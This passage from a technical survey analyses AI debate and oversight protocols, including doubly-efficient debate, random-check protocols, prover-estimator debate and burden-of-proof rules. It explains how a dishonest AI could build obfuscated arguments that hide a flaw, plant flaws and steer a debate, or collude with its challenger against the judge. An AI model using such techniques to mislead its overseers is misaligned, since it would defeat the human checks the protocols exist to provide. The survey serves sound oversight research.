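The theorem shows that this number need not grow with the task, but it is still large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments on the disputed question, because it rejects the claimant if the estimates differ by as little as 1/600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were not trying to make these constants small, and the version they checked by computer uses different ones. But any ordinary survey method would need about 260,000 judgments to estimate a share of about 3/4 to within 1/600 with 95%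 confidence. The theorem therefore does not provide a practical procedure for asking people.

### How much the judge has to read

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), measures the judge's work more precisely. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict.

A computation can be represented as a circuit of simple gates, each with two inputs and one output. The claimant writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger points to one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. With about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate, one for its value, and two for its inputs. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

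The same trick works on the judge's reasoning. If judging a long debate would take thousands of steps, the claimant can write them out and the challenger can dispute one. For any problem that a debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read therefore grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

No protocol could do much better on most problems. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two choices about what to read next, so a judge who reads 20 bits can reach at most about a million places. If the input is longer than that and the answer depends on every part of it, the judge can never see at least one part that matters. Letting the judge choose at random does not help in the most important cases.

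The measure counts bits, regardless of how much effort it takes to determine each one. One bit might record whether a gate's output is 1, or whether a study's method is sound, which could take an expert a day to decide. The paper also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to find the faulty step.

### Replacing the opponent with random checks

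Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two systems with the right incentives and equal ability, one of which must be truthful. They ask whether a single claimant could do the same job when the task depends on human judgment.

Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof with one claimant works for every computation that consults an oracle. The difficulty is the same as in the even-or-odd example, where the outcome depends on every answer being right.

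Chen and colleagues therefore allow only computations they call *ε-robust*, meaning that changing at most a share ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. To produce a false result, a claimant must then falsify more than that share, so a random check has a chance of more than ε of landing on a false answer. Zhang and colleagues' acceptance rule requires knowing *q*, the highest probability that a false claim passes a check. For an ε-robust computation, *q* is at most 1 − ε if the person checking makes no mistakes.

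The claimant must not be able to change its answers after it learns which ones the judge will check. In the simplest protocol, it commits itself as follows:

1. The claimant lists every question the task asks and the oracle's answer to each. It sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, made with a cryptographic hash.
2. It proves that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and that leads to the claimed result under the instructions. Existing cryptographic methods make this proof short.
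3. The judge picks entries at random. The claimant reveals them and shows that they belong to the list it committed to.
4. The judge asks the oracle the same questions and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

The fingerprint works only if the claimant cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint, and a claimant with unlimited computing power could. A second protocol uses a checksum based on error-correcting codes. Many lists share any given checksum, but at most one of them is close to the true list, so a claimant that tells only a few lies can match the checksum with only one list.

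The checksum matters when early answers determine later questions. Suppose the first question is which country's law governs a contract. If the claimant could change its answer later, it could switch to a different set of questions to suit the judge's checks. The checksum prevents this. The judge works backwards from the last set of questions to the first. If all the questions are known in advance, the protocol doesn't need a checksum.

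Chen and colleagues also describe an oracle that the judge needs to query only once, because its answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The claimant commits to one polynomial for its questions and another for the answers, and the judge compares them with the oracle at a single random point. This method again uses the kind of algebra behind IP = PSPACE. It could apply to a database, because a table of entries can be extended to a polynomial in a standard way, but someone the judge trusts would have to evaluate that polynomial at the random point. The method does not apply when the oracle is a person, because a person can answer only real questions.

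The table compares how many oracle queries the judge makes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of successive sets of questions. Where σ appears, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ.

| Protocol | Condition on the task or oracle | Oracle queries | Dishonest party's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, fixed answers | None beyond a checkable record | At most 1 | Unlimited |
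| Debate, varying answers | Result changes by at most *K* times the change in the answers | *K*² | Unlimited |
| Lone claimant, all questions known in advance | ε-robust | σ/ε | Unlimited |
| Lone claimant, checksum | ε-robust | σ*d*/ε | Unlimited |
| Lone claimant, fingerprint | ε-robust | 1/ε | Limited |
| Lone claimant, algebraic oracle | Answers follow a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Limited |

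### A contract with 1,000 judgments

Suppose a verdict on a contract depends on 1,000 human judgments, and changing the verdict requires falsifying more than 5% of them. If that many are false, a single random check misses them with probability below 0.95, so 59 checks all miss them with probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With an able opposing debater, a human needs to check only one judgment, because the debater can point to a false one.

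The gap widens as fewer lies are needed to change the verdict. With 59 random checks, the chance of finding a lie would be about 45% if ten lies were enough and about 6% if one were enough, while the opponent would need only one query in either case.

This calculation leaves out most of the work. The claimant must commit to all 1,000 answers before the judge picks any, and prove that the instructions lead from those answers to the verdict. Before making its single query, the opponent must go through the contract and predict what people would say about each passage. Debate saves human time but uses more computer time. Human error also affects the comparison, because an honest claimant whose answers differed from the reviewers' on 2% of questions would pass all 59 checks only about 30% of the time.

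A real contract might also not be robust. Chen and colleagues take the contract example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who chose it because a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. Both groups want every passage to be correct. If the verdict is "acceptable" only when all 1,000 passages are, one false judgment can reverse it, so the computation is not 5% robust or even 0.1% robust.

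Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would not help with this contract. If five people judged each passage, there would be 5,000 judgments, and three false ones could be enough for a bad passage to pass. The judge would have to check more than 3,000 judgments for a 95% chance of finding one of the three, compared with 950 of 1,000 if one person judged each passage. Redundancy would have to link the passages, as error-correcting codes link the parts of a message. Chen and colleagues leave open how to do this.

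Robustness is more plausible when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. Chen and colleagues argue that a result that one mistaken reviewer could overturn would not mean much anyway. That argument is reasonable for a review of 200 studies, but a conclusion about a contract can depend on one clause.

### Which assumptions are easier to accept

The formal debate requires weaker assumptions than Chen and colleagues suggest. If the honest debater can do the task and predict human judgments accurately, it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so the debaters do not have to be equally able. The challenger's goal can be to win rather than to find the truth, because its best move against a false claim is to identify a real mistake, provided the judge checks steps correctly.

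Debate needs a challenger that finds the mistake and reports it. Two copies of one model may both overlook the same error, as sometimes happened in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, or two systems may cooperate against the judge. In either case, the protocol accepts the false claim and the judge sees nothing unusual. Random checks avoid this weakness because they don't rely on an AI system to find and report the error.

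The lone-claimant protocols need robustness instead, and someone has to establish it before the review starts. If a designer assumes robustness of 5% and the true figure is 0.1%, the protocol still runs as before, but its guarantee doesn't hold. Chen and colleagues suggest future experiments to find out which realistic tasks are robust.

Their protocols also need precise instructions, because the claimant has to prove mathematically that it followed them. Any step that calls for interpretation must therefore become an oracle query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow instructions in ordinary language, such as to leave out studies with clear flaws, as long as a person could check each step. But they too need a complete record that a person could in principle verify, and they leave open what happens when some of the human answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task when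 the judge has no description of the method.

An opponent does better than random checks only because it can locate the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which the challenger cannot check everything. In its example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it. If the claimant says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, at least one-sixth of the papers in the field must be misreported, so a challenger that picks at random from the papers listed as supporting the claim has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. If the claimant says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50.

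Li and colleagues let the challenger object that such a claim is too sensitive, in which case the claimant loses. A challenger of limited ability therefore ends up making its own random checks, and it needs a condition much like robustness. Within a single step of the argument, Chen and colleagues' robustness is a special case of Li and colleagues' condition. Debate can do without robustness only when the challenger can go through the whole task, and it loses this advantage if a flaw is too hard to find.

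A user can combine the two approaches. In the contract example, the judge could check the one judgment an opponent thinks is false and another 59 at random, for a total of 60 queries. A capable opponent catches the single fatal clause that random checks would probably miss. If the opponent is incompetent or colluding, the random checks still catch widespread fraud, provided the claimant committed to its answers first.

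### Whether systems would learn to play this way

A proof that the honest side can win does not show that training would produce an honest side. Lechner and colleagues study this gap with a series of yes-or-no questions. For each one, the claimant proposes an answer, the two sides argue, and the judge reaches a verdict using a rule the debaters don't know. The debaters see the verdicts but never the right answers. A mistake is a round in which the claimant proposes the wrong answer.

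In one of their examples, the same question comes up repeatedly, and the claimant can use either of two arguments. The good argument always leads to the right verdict, while the bad one leads the judge to accept whatever the challenger says. A claimant that chooses at random starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument a quarter of the time. If the challenger then agrees, the judge confirms the wrong answer, and the claimant never has a reason to change it. Averaged over all starts, at least a quarter of the answers are therefore wrong, however long the series lasts.

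A challenger that agrees with everything counts as optimal if the goal is to minimise losses in the worst case. In the worst case, the claimant always has the right answer and an irrefutable argument, so every challenger loses every round. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses a challenger could have avoided. Under that measure, the challenger should contradict the claimant, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5 in total. Ordinary training would probably produce this strategy too, because contradicting the claimant always wins against the bad argument and agreeing always loses, while the challenger's reply makes no difference against the good argument. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the usual theoretical goal than to debate training in practice.

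In another example, which is harder to dismiss, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of the rounds even when both sides minimise their avoidable losses, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments that teach them the most about the judge's rule. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperating systems deserves more attention. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and the case for debate starts from the worry that AI systems may not have that goal.

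Their results on mistaken judges apply even to cooperating debaters. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, *k* false labels add about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. In debate, for some sets of possible judging rules where perfect verdicts would allow *d* mistakes, *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *dk*. If *d* is large, a judge who is rarely wrong can still produce debaters that are often wrong. A randomised strategy limits the expected number of mistakes to 16*dk*.

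## Debate when a flaw is too hard to find

The proofs for two debaters rely on an honest challenger that can find the faulty step in a false argument. Doubly-efficient debate makes this possible by having the claimant write out every step, which is impractical if the full argument is enormous. Recursive debate avoids this by having the claimant split its claim into a few sub-claims. The challenger picks one it thinks is false, the claimant splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what is left. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this fails if a dishonest claimant splits the claim so that nobody can tell which part is false. They called the result an *obfuscated argument*.

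### How to hide a flaw

A version of their simplest example concerns a number too large to factor. Suppose it is the product of two different primes, and the claimant says it is prime. Computers can quickly show that it is not prime without finding its factors. The claimant divides the whole numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false, because exactly one of the two primes is smaller than the square root. Both debaters know this, but to pick the false sub-claim each time a range is split, the challenger would have to factor the number.

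If the ranges are well chosen, the challenger can honestly say only that each sub-claim has about a 1% chance of being false. A dishonest challenger can raise the same kind of objection to a true claim. For example, an honest claimant might defend, step by step, a test showing that the number isn't prime. The opponent can reply that one of the steps must be wrong, though it doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this particular trick. Mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than the number's factors, so if nobody finds any, that is some evidence that there are none. They had more trouble with the physics problems that people debated in their experiments. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every problem they were studying, and it looked much like an honest one. The honest arguments were also long. Two of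 them had reached about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge would often have needed to be 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments.

They also give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues for "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. A similar trick splits each of the two again, giving four statements, one of which is false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

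The recipe works only if the honest debater can't tell whether statements like A are true. Experts often can, but their knowledge may not help with an argument written for a layperson. A physicist may know an answer from solving hundreds of similar problems, but the argument in front of the judge goes through dozens of small steps the physicist doesn't normally think about. Barnes has since said that the recipe may not work for every false claim, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is organised.

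### One false sub-claim in a hundred

Suppose a judge faces 1,000 arguments, each with 100 sub-claims that must all be true. Half of the arguments are sound, and each of the others has one false sub-claim that neither debater can locate. If the judge expects the challenger to point to the flaw, the challenger has to guess and is right 1% of the time. The judge therefore accepts 495 of the 500 flawed arguments.

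The judge could check more sub-claims at random and reject an argument if any of them is false. The table assumes that the judge checks them without error.

| Sub-claims checked per argument | Sound arguments accepted | False arguments accepted | Share of accepted arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 495 | 50.3% |
| 50 | 500 | 250 | 66.7% |
| 95 | 500 | 25 | 95.2% |

The judge has to check nearly everything to be reasonably safe, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. The judge could instead reject every argument that might hide a flaw, but this would reject all 500 sound arguments along with the 500 false ones, because the challenger makes the same complaint about both.

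A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that the honest side could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion often comes from experience, such as a feeling that a certain approach to a physics problem will get messy, and that debate is a poor way to convey this to a judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make it wrong. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Five years later, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described avoiding the problem as "an area of active research".

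### Estimating instead of accusing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the challenger's job easier by having it estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, instead of identifying which one is false. The claimant is called the prover and the challenger the estimator. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a first version in 2025. UK AISI wrote its safety case, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), with this protocol in mind.

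A debate goes as follows:

1. The claimant answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The claimant earns a small opening reward, which is larger if the estimator thinks its answer is likely.
2. The claimant says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be false together.
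4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the claim that the claimant split. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the claimant predicted, the claimant gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the claimant loses points.
5. The claimant picks one sub-claim, and the process repeats from step 2. At the last level a person judges the sub-claim, and the claimant gains or loses points according to how far the estimator's figure was from the verdict.

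The estimator loses whatever the claimant gains. The stakes rise at each level, so the estimator loses more for a late mistake than for an early one.

### Two levels with payoffs

Suppose a true claim rests on four pieces of evidence, any three of which would be enough. Each piece in turn rests on four smaller facts, any three of which would be enough. The claimant knows that all the evidence and facts are true. The stakes are 1/8 for the opening answer, 1/4 at the first split, 1/2 at the second and 1 for the human verdict.

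An honest estimator gives every statement a probability of 100%. The claimant earns the full opening reward of 0.125 and nothing more, because there are no errors to point out.

Now suppose the estimator lies and says the main claim is only 20% likely. The average opening reward falls to 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.025. The claimant says the figure is too low and presents the four pieces of evidence. To be consistent, the estimator must now say there is an 80% chance that at least two of them are false. It can keep its error on each piece as small as possible by saying there is an 80% chance that exactly two are false, with every pair equally likely. It then gives each piece a 60% chance of being true.

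The claimant picks one of them and again says the figure is too low. At the next split the estimator needs a 40% chance that two of the four facts are false, so it gives each fact 80%. A person then judges one fact and finds it true, so the estimator's figure was 0.2 too low. The estimator could also have admitted the truth earlier, but it would have lost just as much:

| Estimator | Opening | First split | Second split | Human verdict | Claimant's total |
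|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Lies, then tells the truth at the first split | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Lies, then tells the truth at the second split | 0.025 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Lies to the end | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.225 |

The estimator can halve its error at each level, but the stakes double, so it always loses 0.2 by lying and avoids a loss of only 0.1.

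In an obfuscated argument with the same stakes, the claimant defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims that must all be true, and then splits one of those into ten more. Splitting every sub-claim this way would produce 100 statements, only one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Both know the main claim is false, so the estimator gives it a 0% chance of being true and the claimant gets no opening reward. The estimator says that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false, which makes each of them 90% likely to be true. At the second split, it gives each statement a 99% chance. These figures are all consistent, so the claimant gains nothing at either split.

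That leaves the human verdict. If the claimant says 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. If it says 99% is too high, the gains and losses are reversed, and the average is still zero. The estimator therefore keeps the liar from gaining anything on average without finding the flaw, while an honest claimant with a true claim gets at least 0.125.

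### Why true claims need stability

The payoffs for the true claim depended on the claim surviving the loss of any one piece of evidence. Suppose instead that it needs 100 sub-claims to be true, and all of them are. A lying estimator can give the claim 0%, say that one of the 100 is false, and give each of them 99%. The claimant knows that all 100 are true, but whichever one it picks, the person's verdict shows an error of only 0.01. With one split and stakes of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, the claimant's total is 0.01, far below the 0.25 it would get with an honest estimator and barely above the zero a lying claimant would get.

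Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a *stability condition*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being reported wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together. If an argument has four true sub-claims and needs only three of them, ρ is 2, because it takes two errors to change the conclusion. If it has 100 sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 100.

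The stakes must grow by a factor of ρ at each level to offset the estimator's ability to shrink its error. For an argument with *d* levels, an honest claimant is then sure of an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/8 in the two-level example. With ρ = 100 and a single split, this falls to 1/10,000, while the human verdict can still move the score by nearly a full point. Such a small advantage would take a great many debates to detect.

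False claims need no such condition. No matter how the claimant splits a false claim, the estimator only has to choose figures whose errors the claimant can't predict. An unstable argument makes it easier for a dishonest estimator to defeat a true claim, but it doesn't help a dishonest claimant. The protocol therefore rejects all unstable arguments, including sound ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they see no way for the protocol to tell the sound ones from the unsound. A true claim can have any number of unstable arguments, as long as the claimant can find one stable argument for it.

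The main theorem in the first version was wrong because it defined stability by how much the probability of one sub-claim could change given the others. The 2026 version uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as authors.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the first version, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always have avoided accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting true claims whose arguments look the same as obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the protocol did this for her original examples. That seems right, since those arguments fail if a single step does. But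 the protocol is better than rejecting every large argument, because it can accept the stable ones.

### What the estimator has to know

The claimant earned nothing from the obfuscated argument because it didn't know where the flaw was. A claimant that had inserted the flaw itself could lead the debate to the false statement, say that the estimator's 99% is too high, and gain 0.99 when the person finds the statement false. It would then earn more by defending a false claim than an honest claimant earns by defending a true one.

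The theorem rules this out by letting the estimator consult the claimant's strategy as often as it needs to. When a commenter asked what happens if only the claimant can locate the flaw, Irving replied that the two sides should be the same model or similar ones. He thought a claimant shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that has access to its reasoning or context. He expected the protocol to fail if the claimant is a much stronger model.

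The estimator also needs more computation than the claimant. The proof's upper limit on the extra work includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is about 16,000 for four sub-claims and 11 billion for ten, so the result is useful only for small splits. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it doesn't provide a way to build one. It adjusts the estimates step by step until the claimant can't tell them from the truth, and each adjustment requires knowing the right answers. Training would have to find the estimator another way.

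### Picking sub-claims by chance

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The challenger doesn't estimate anything. It checks how much the conclusion depends on each sub-claim, then picks one by lot:

1. The claimant answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says whether each is true. These answers must lead to its main answer under a rule both sides accept, such as a majority vote.
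2. The challenger works out how sensitive the conclusion is to false answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the claimant loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule, and the claimant must split that one.
4. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim. The claimant wins if its answer matches the person's.

The measure is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A "block" is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all wrong, and the sensitivity measures how thinly a liar can spread its lies. If the sensitivity is ρ, the challenger can sample sub-claims so that it has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the lies would change the conclusion. This is the same ρ as in the stability condition.

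The best draw is sometimes uneven. Suppose a claim requires one essential fact and at least three out of four supporting facts, and the claimant says all five are true. A liar can change the conclusion by lying about either the essential fact or two of the supporting ones. If the challenger drew evenly from the five, it would catch a lie about the essential fact only one time in five. It does better by drawing the essential fact with probability 1/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Either kind of lie then has a 1/3 chance of being caught, so the sensitivity is 3.

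A false main answer rests on at least one false answer at each level, so over *d* levels the challenger catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An honest claimant with a suitable argument wins every time, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. Suppose an argument has five levels, each requiring three out of four sub-claims to be true. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 final statements, but the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 32. A judge who runs up to 95 debates, each needing one human judgment, will catch the lie with 95% probability. If all four sub-claims had to be true at each level, the chance would be only 1 in 1,024, and random sampling would save the judge no work.

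### From an equilibrium to a dominant strategy

In prover-estimator debate, for each dishonest claimant there is an estimator that keeps the claimant's payoff low, but different claimants may require different estimators. The guarantee therefore applies to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the claimant, so that it adapts to what the claimant has learned.

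Li and colleagues' challenger picks a sub-claim at random, whoever it faces. They describe honest play as a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. This is clearly true for a claimant that has a suitable argument for the right answer, because it always wins. It is only approximately true for the challenger. Against a claimant that always lies about the first sub-claim, always picking the first would work better than picking at random. But over enough repeated debates, random picks also catch almost every false answer, so the challenger has little to gain from a cleverer strategy.

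Under the new protocol, the challenger also doesn't need to know what the claimant knows. A claimant that planted the flaw can't steer the debate towards or away from it, because the draw decides where the debate goes. The challenger needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. An ordinary program could work out that dependence for small splits.

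Li and colleagues' guarantee against false answers is also stronger. The guarantee in prover-estimator debate concerns the claimant's average payoff over many questions. Suppose a claimant answers 999 questions out of 1,000 correctly and lies about the other one. With an honest payoff of 0.125, the lie should lower its average by about 0.0001, a difference that the estimator's errors can easily hide. That may be good enough for training, where the aim is to give honest answers a higher payoff overall, but not if the one lie matters a great deal. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds in the worst case, so a false answer to any question has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of being caught.

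### How many human judgments are unavoidable

Li and colleagues prove that better rules can't reduce the number of judgments much further. Suppose that every split of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that the final statements all require separate human judgments. Then any method that is right with 95% probability, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgments. This minimum is 29 for the five-level argument, where the protocol uses 95, and 90 for a single split into 100 sub-claims that must all be true.

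Suppose a judge makes only *m* judgments. A liar can look for a set of false answers that would change the conclusion and that the judge is unlikely to check. When sensitivity is high, there are many such sets with little overlap, and *m* judgments can't cover them all. Unless the judge checks one of the false answers, the debate looks exactly as it would if the claim were true.

This lower bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks at most one question. In doubly-efficient debate, the challenger can predict what people would say, whereas the lower bound assumes that neither the judge nor an honest challenger can know this without asking.

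That assumption treats human judgment as a black box. The methods behind IP = PSPACE avoid such limits, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could work for human judgment. They are more hopeful about using the challenger's abilities. In Barnes's example about prime numbers, people who know the mathematics can quickly tell whether a step in the proof is right, but not whether a given range contains a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference might accept the proof without checking every step.

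### Whether real arguments are stable

Both protocols are useful only if true claims usually have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this in fields that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, such as empirical science and law. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on a long series of human judgments all being exactly right. For mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, they suggest checking the proof by computer and using debate for the rest.

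Much of what people want to know about AI output falls between these cases. The claim that `sorted(set(xs))` works for every list is false because the code fails on one kind of list. The true claim that `sorted(xs)` works for every list depends just as much on the code handling each kind correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a claimant could defend code with enough tests that no single one is decisive. This gives a stable argument that the code usually works, which is a weaker claim than that it always does.

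Independent evidence is one source of stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025, for the first version of the protocol, that claims supported by enough independent pieces of evidence always have a stable argument. But they asked whether a person could tell if three pieces of evidence were independent. If three studies use the same faulty data, the error in that data undermines all three.

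Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, so some of the trouble may have come from how they argued. But she also pointed out that some knowledge may have no compact and stable argument to support it, such as what a model knows when it has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. Nobody has measured how common such cases are. Irving said that later experiments on debate had been too small or too limited to detect obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of UK AISI's safety case, proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook proof but the judge can't. They argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to find evidence about which proof the book was likely to contain.

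It is equally uncertain whether trained models would play as the theorems assume. Guan and Hou ran into problems when they trained language models on prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are easier to train than Stackelberg equilibria, but they offer no experiments. Training may be difficult even so, because the reward for honesty can be small. In a single debate over their five-level argument, an honest claimant always wins, but a liar can win up to 31 times out of 32, or about 97% of the time, which is only about three percentage points less. Both protocols also assume that the human verdict is correct. If people wrongly rejected 5% of an honest claimant's final statements, and a liar learned to use statements that people nearly always judged correctly, lying would win more often than honesty.

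## How the burden of proof changes the comparison

In every protocol, the burden of proof determines what happens to claims that nobody has proved or refuted. When nobody can tell a sound argument from an unsound one, prover-estimator debate rejects both, while doubly-efficient debate accepts both because the claimant's answer stands unless the challenger finds a mistake.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes Gaskins, who called the burden of proof in law "a decision rule for drawing inferences from lack of knowledge". In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) point out that courts need such a rule because a judge has to give judgment even when the matter is unclear. They warn that an AI system that decided cases on weak evidence without applying burden-of-proof rules would bypass a fundamental part of procedural justice.

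The protocols differ widely in how they treat an unsettled claim.

| Protocol | Who bears the burden | If nothing is settled | Error the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakken's persuasion dialogue | Whoever owes the next reply | That party loses | Depends on when the exchange stops |
| Cross-examination in *LM vs LM* | Mostly the challenger | The claim stands if no contradiction appears | Accepting false claims |
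| Prover–verifier deliberation | The claimant | The claim fails | Rejecting true claims |
| Consultancy and debate with a forced choice | Nobody, by rule | The judge's leaning decides | Depends on the judge |
| Debate training with split votes | Neither side | Each side earns half the reward | Neither |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The challenger | The answer stands | Accepting false claims |
| Lone claimant with random checks | The claimant | The claim fails unless it passes every check | Rejecting true claims |
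| Prover-estimator debate | The claimant, who needs a stable argument | The claimant earns almost nothing | Rejecting true claims |

The last column gives only the direction in which the default pushes, since a challenger can accept a false claim before the default applies.

### Three burdens and a standard

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several things. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the judge remains unconvinced at the end. It normally stays with one party throughout. The table lists this burden for most of the protocols.

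The *burden of production* is the duty to bring enough evidence for an issue to be worth considering. In many legal systems, a defendant who pleads self-defence has this burden and must point to some evidence of it. The prosecution then has the burden of persuasion and must disprove the claim. A debater who says the sorting code fails has a similar burden to name an input on which it fails.

The *tactical burden* falls on whichever party would lose if the exchange stopped now. It follows from the state of the argument, not from a rule that assigns it, and can change with every move, as it did five times in the sorting dialogue. Prakken's burden to attack works this way, and under his rule for who is ahead, the party that has the burden when the dialogue ends loses.

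A *proof standard* sets how strong a case must be to meet the burden of persuasion. In most civil cases, a claim has to be more likely true than false, while in criminal cases the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Two protocols can therefore put the burden on the same party and still lead to different verdicts, as Haiku's standard instructions and its stricter ones did.

### What the two errors cost

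The right standard depends on how much harm each error does. Let C_FA be the cost of accepting a false claim and C_FR the cost of rejecting a true one, and suppose correct verdicts cost nothing. If the claim is true with probability *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_FR,

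which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

The threshold depends only on the ratio *r* = C_FA/C_FR. The user should accept the claim when *p* is above *r*/(*r* + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual civil standard. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold is 80%, and if it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%.

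For the sorting code, suppose that 80 of every 100 such claims by the model are true, and that three-quarters of the false ones survive the questions about the empty list, negative numbers and a list already in order. That leaves 80 true claims and 15 false ones, so a surviving claim has about an 84% chance of being true. The user should accept it if *r* is below 80/15, or about 5.3. Accepting is sensible if the code orders the suggestions in a search box, where a missing duplicate does little harm. The user should reject the code on the same evidence if it sorts payments, because dropping a duplicate would turn two equal payments into one.

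### Haiku's verdicts at different costs

A user can accept every answer or reject every answer without asking a challenger. By the same calculation, a protocol is worth using only if it does better than both of these policies.

In the second GPQA run reported by Zhang and colleagues, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 false first answers and 101 of its 151 true ones, rejecting the other 50. The comparison of the three policies below counts each rejected true answer as a loss of 1.

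| Policy | Total cost | *r* = 1 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 47*r* | 47 | 235 | 940 |
| Follow Haiku | 7*r* + 50 | 57 | 85 | 190 |
| Reject every answer | 151 | 151 | 151 | 151 |

Following Haiku gives a lower weighted total of errors than accepting everything when 7*r* + 50 < 47*r*, which means *r* is above 50/40 = 1.25. It gives a lower total than rejecting everything when 7*r* + 50 < 151, which means *r* is below 101/7, or about 14.4. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad would therefore have done better to accept all of Sonnet's answers, and someone who considers accepting a false answer 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct one would have done better to reject them all.

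The upper limit is the ratio of true to false answers among those Haiku accepted, and the lower limit is the same ratio among the rest. A challenger is useful when the harm to the user of accepting a false answer, divided by the harm of rejecting a true one, falls between these limits.

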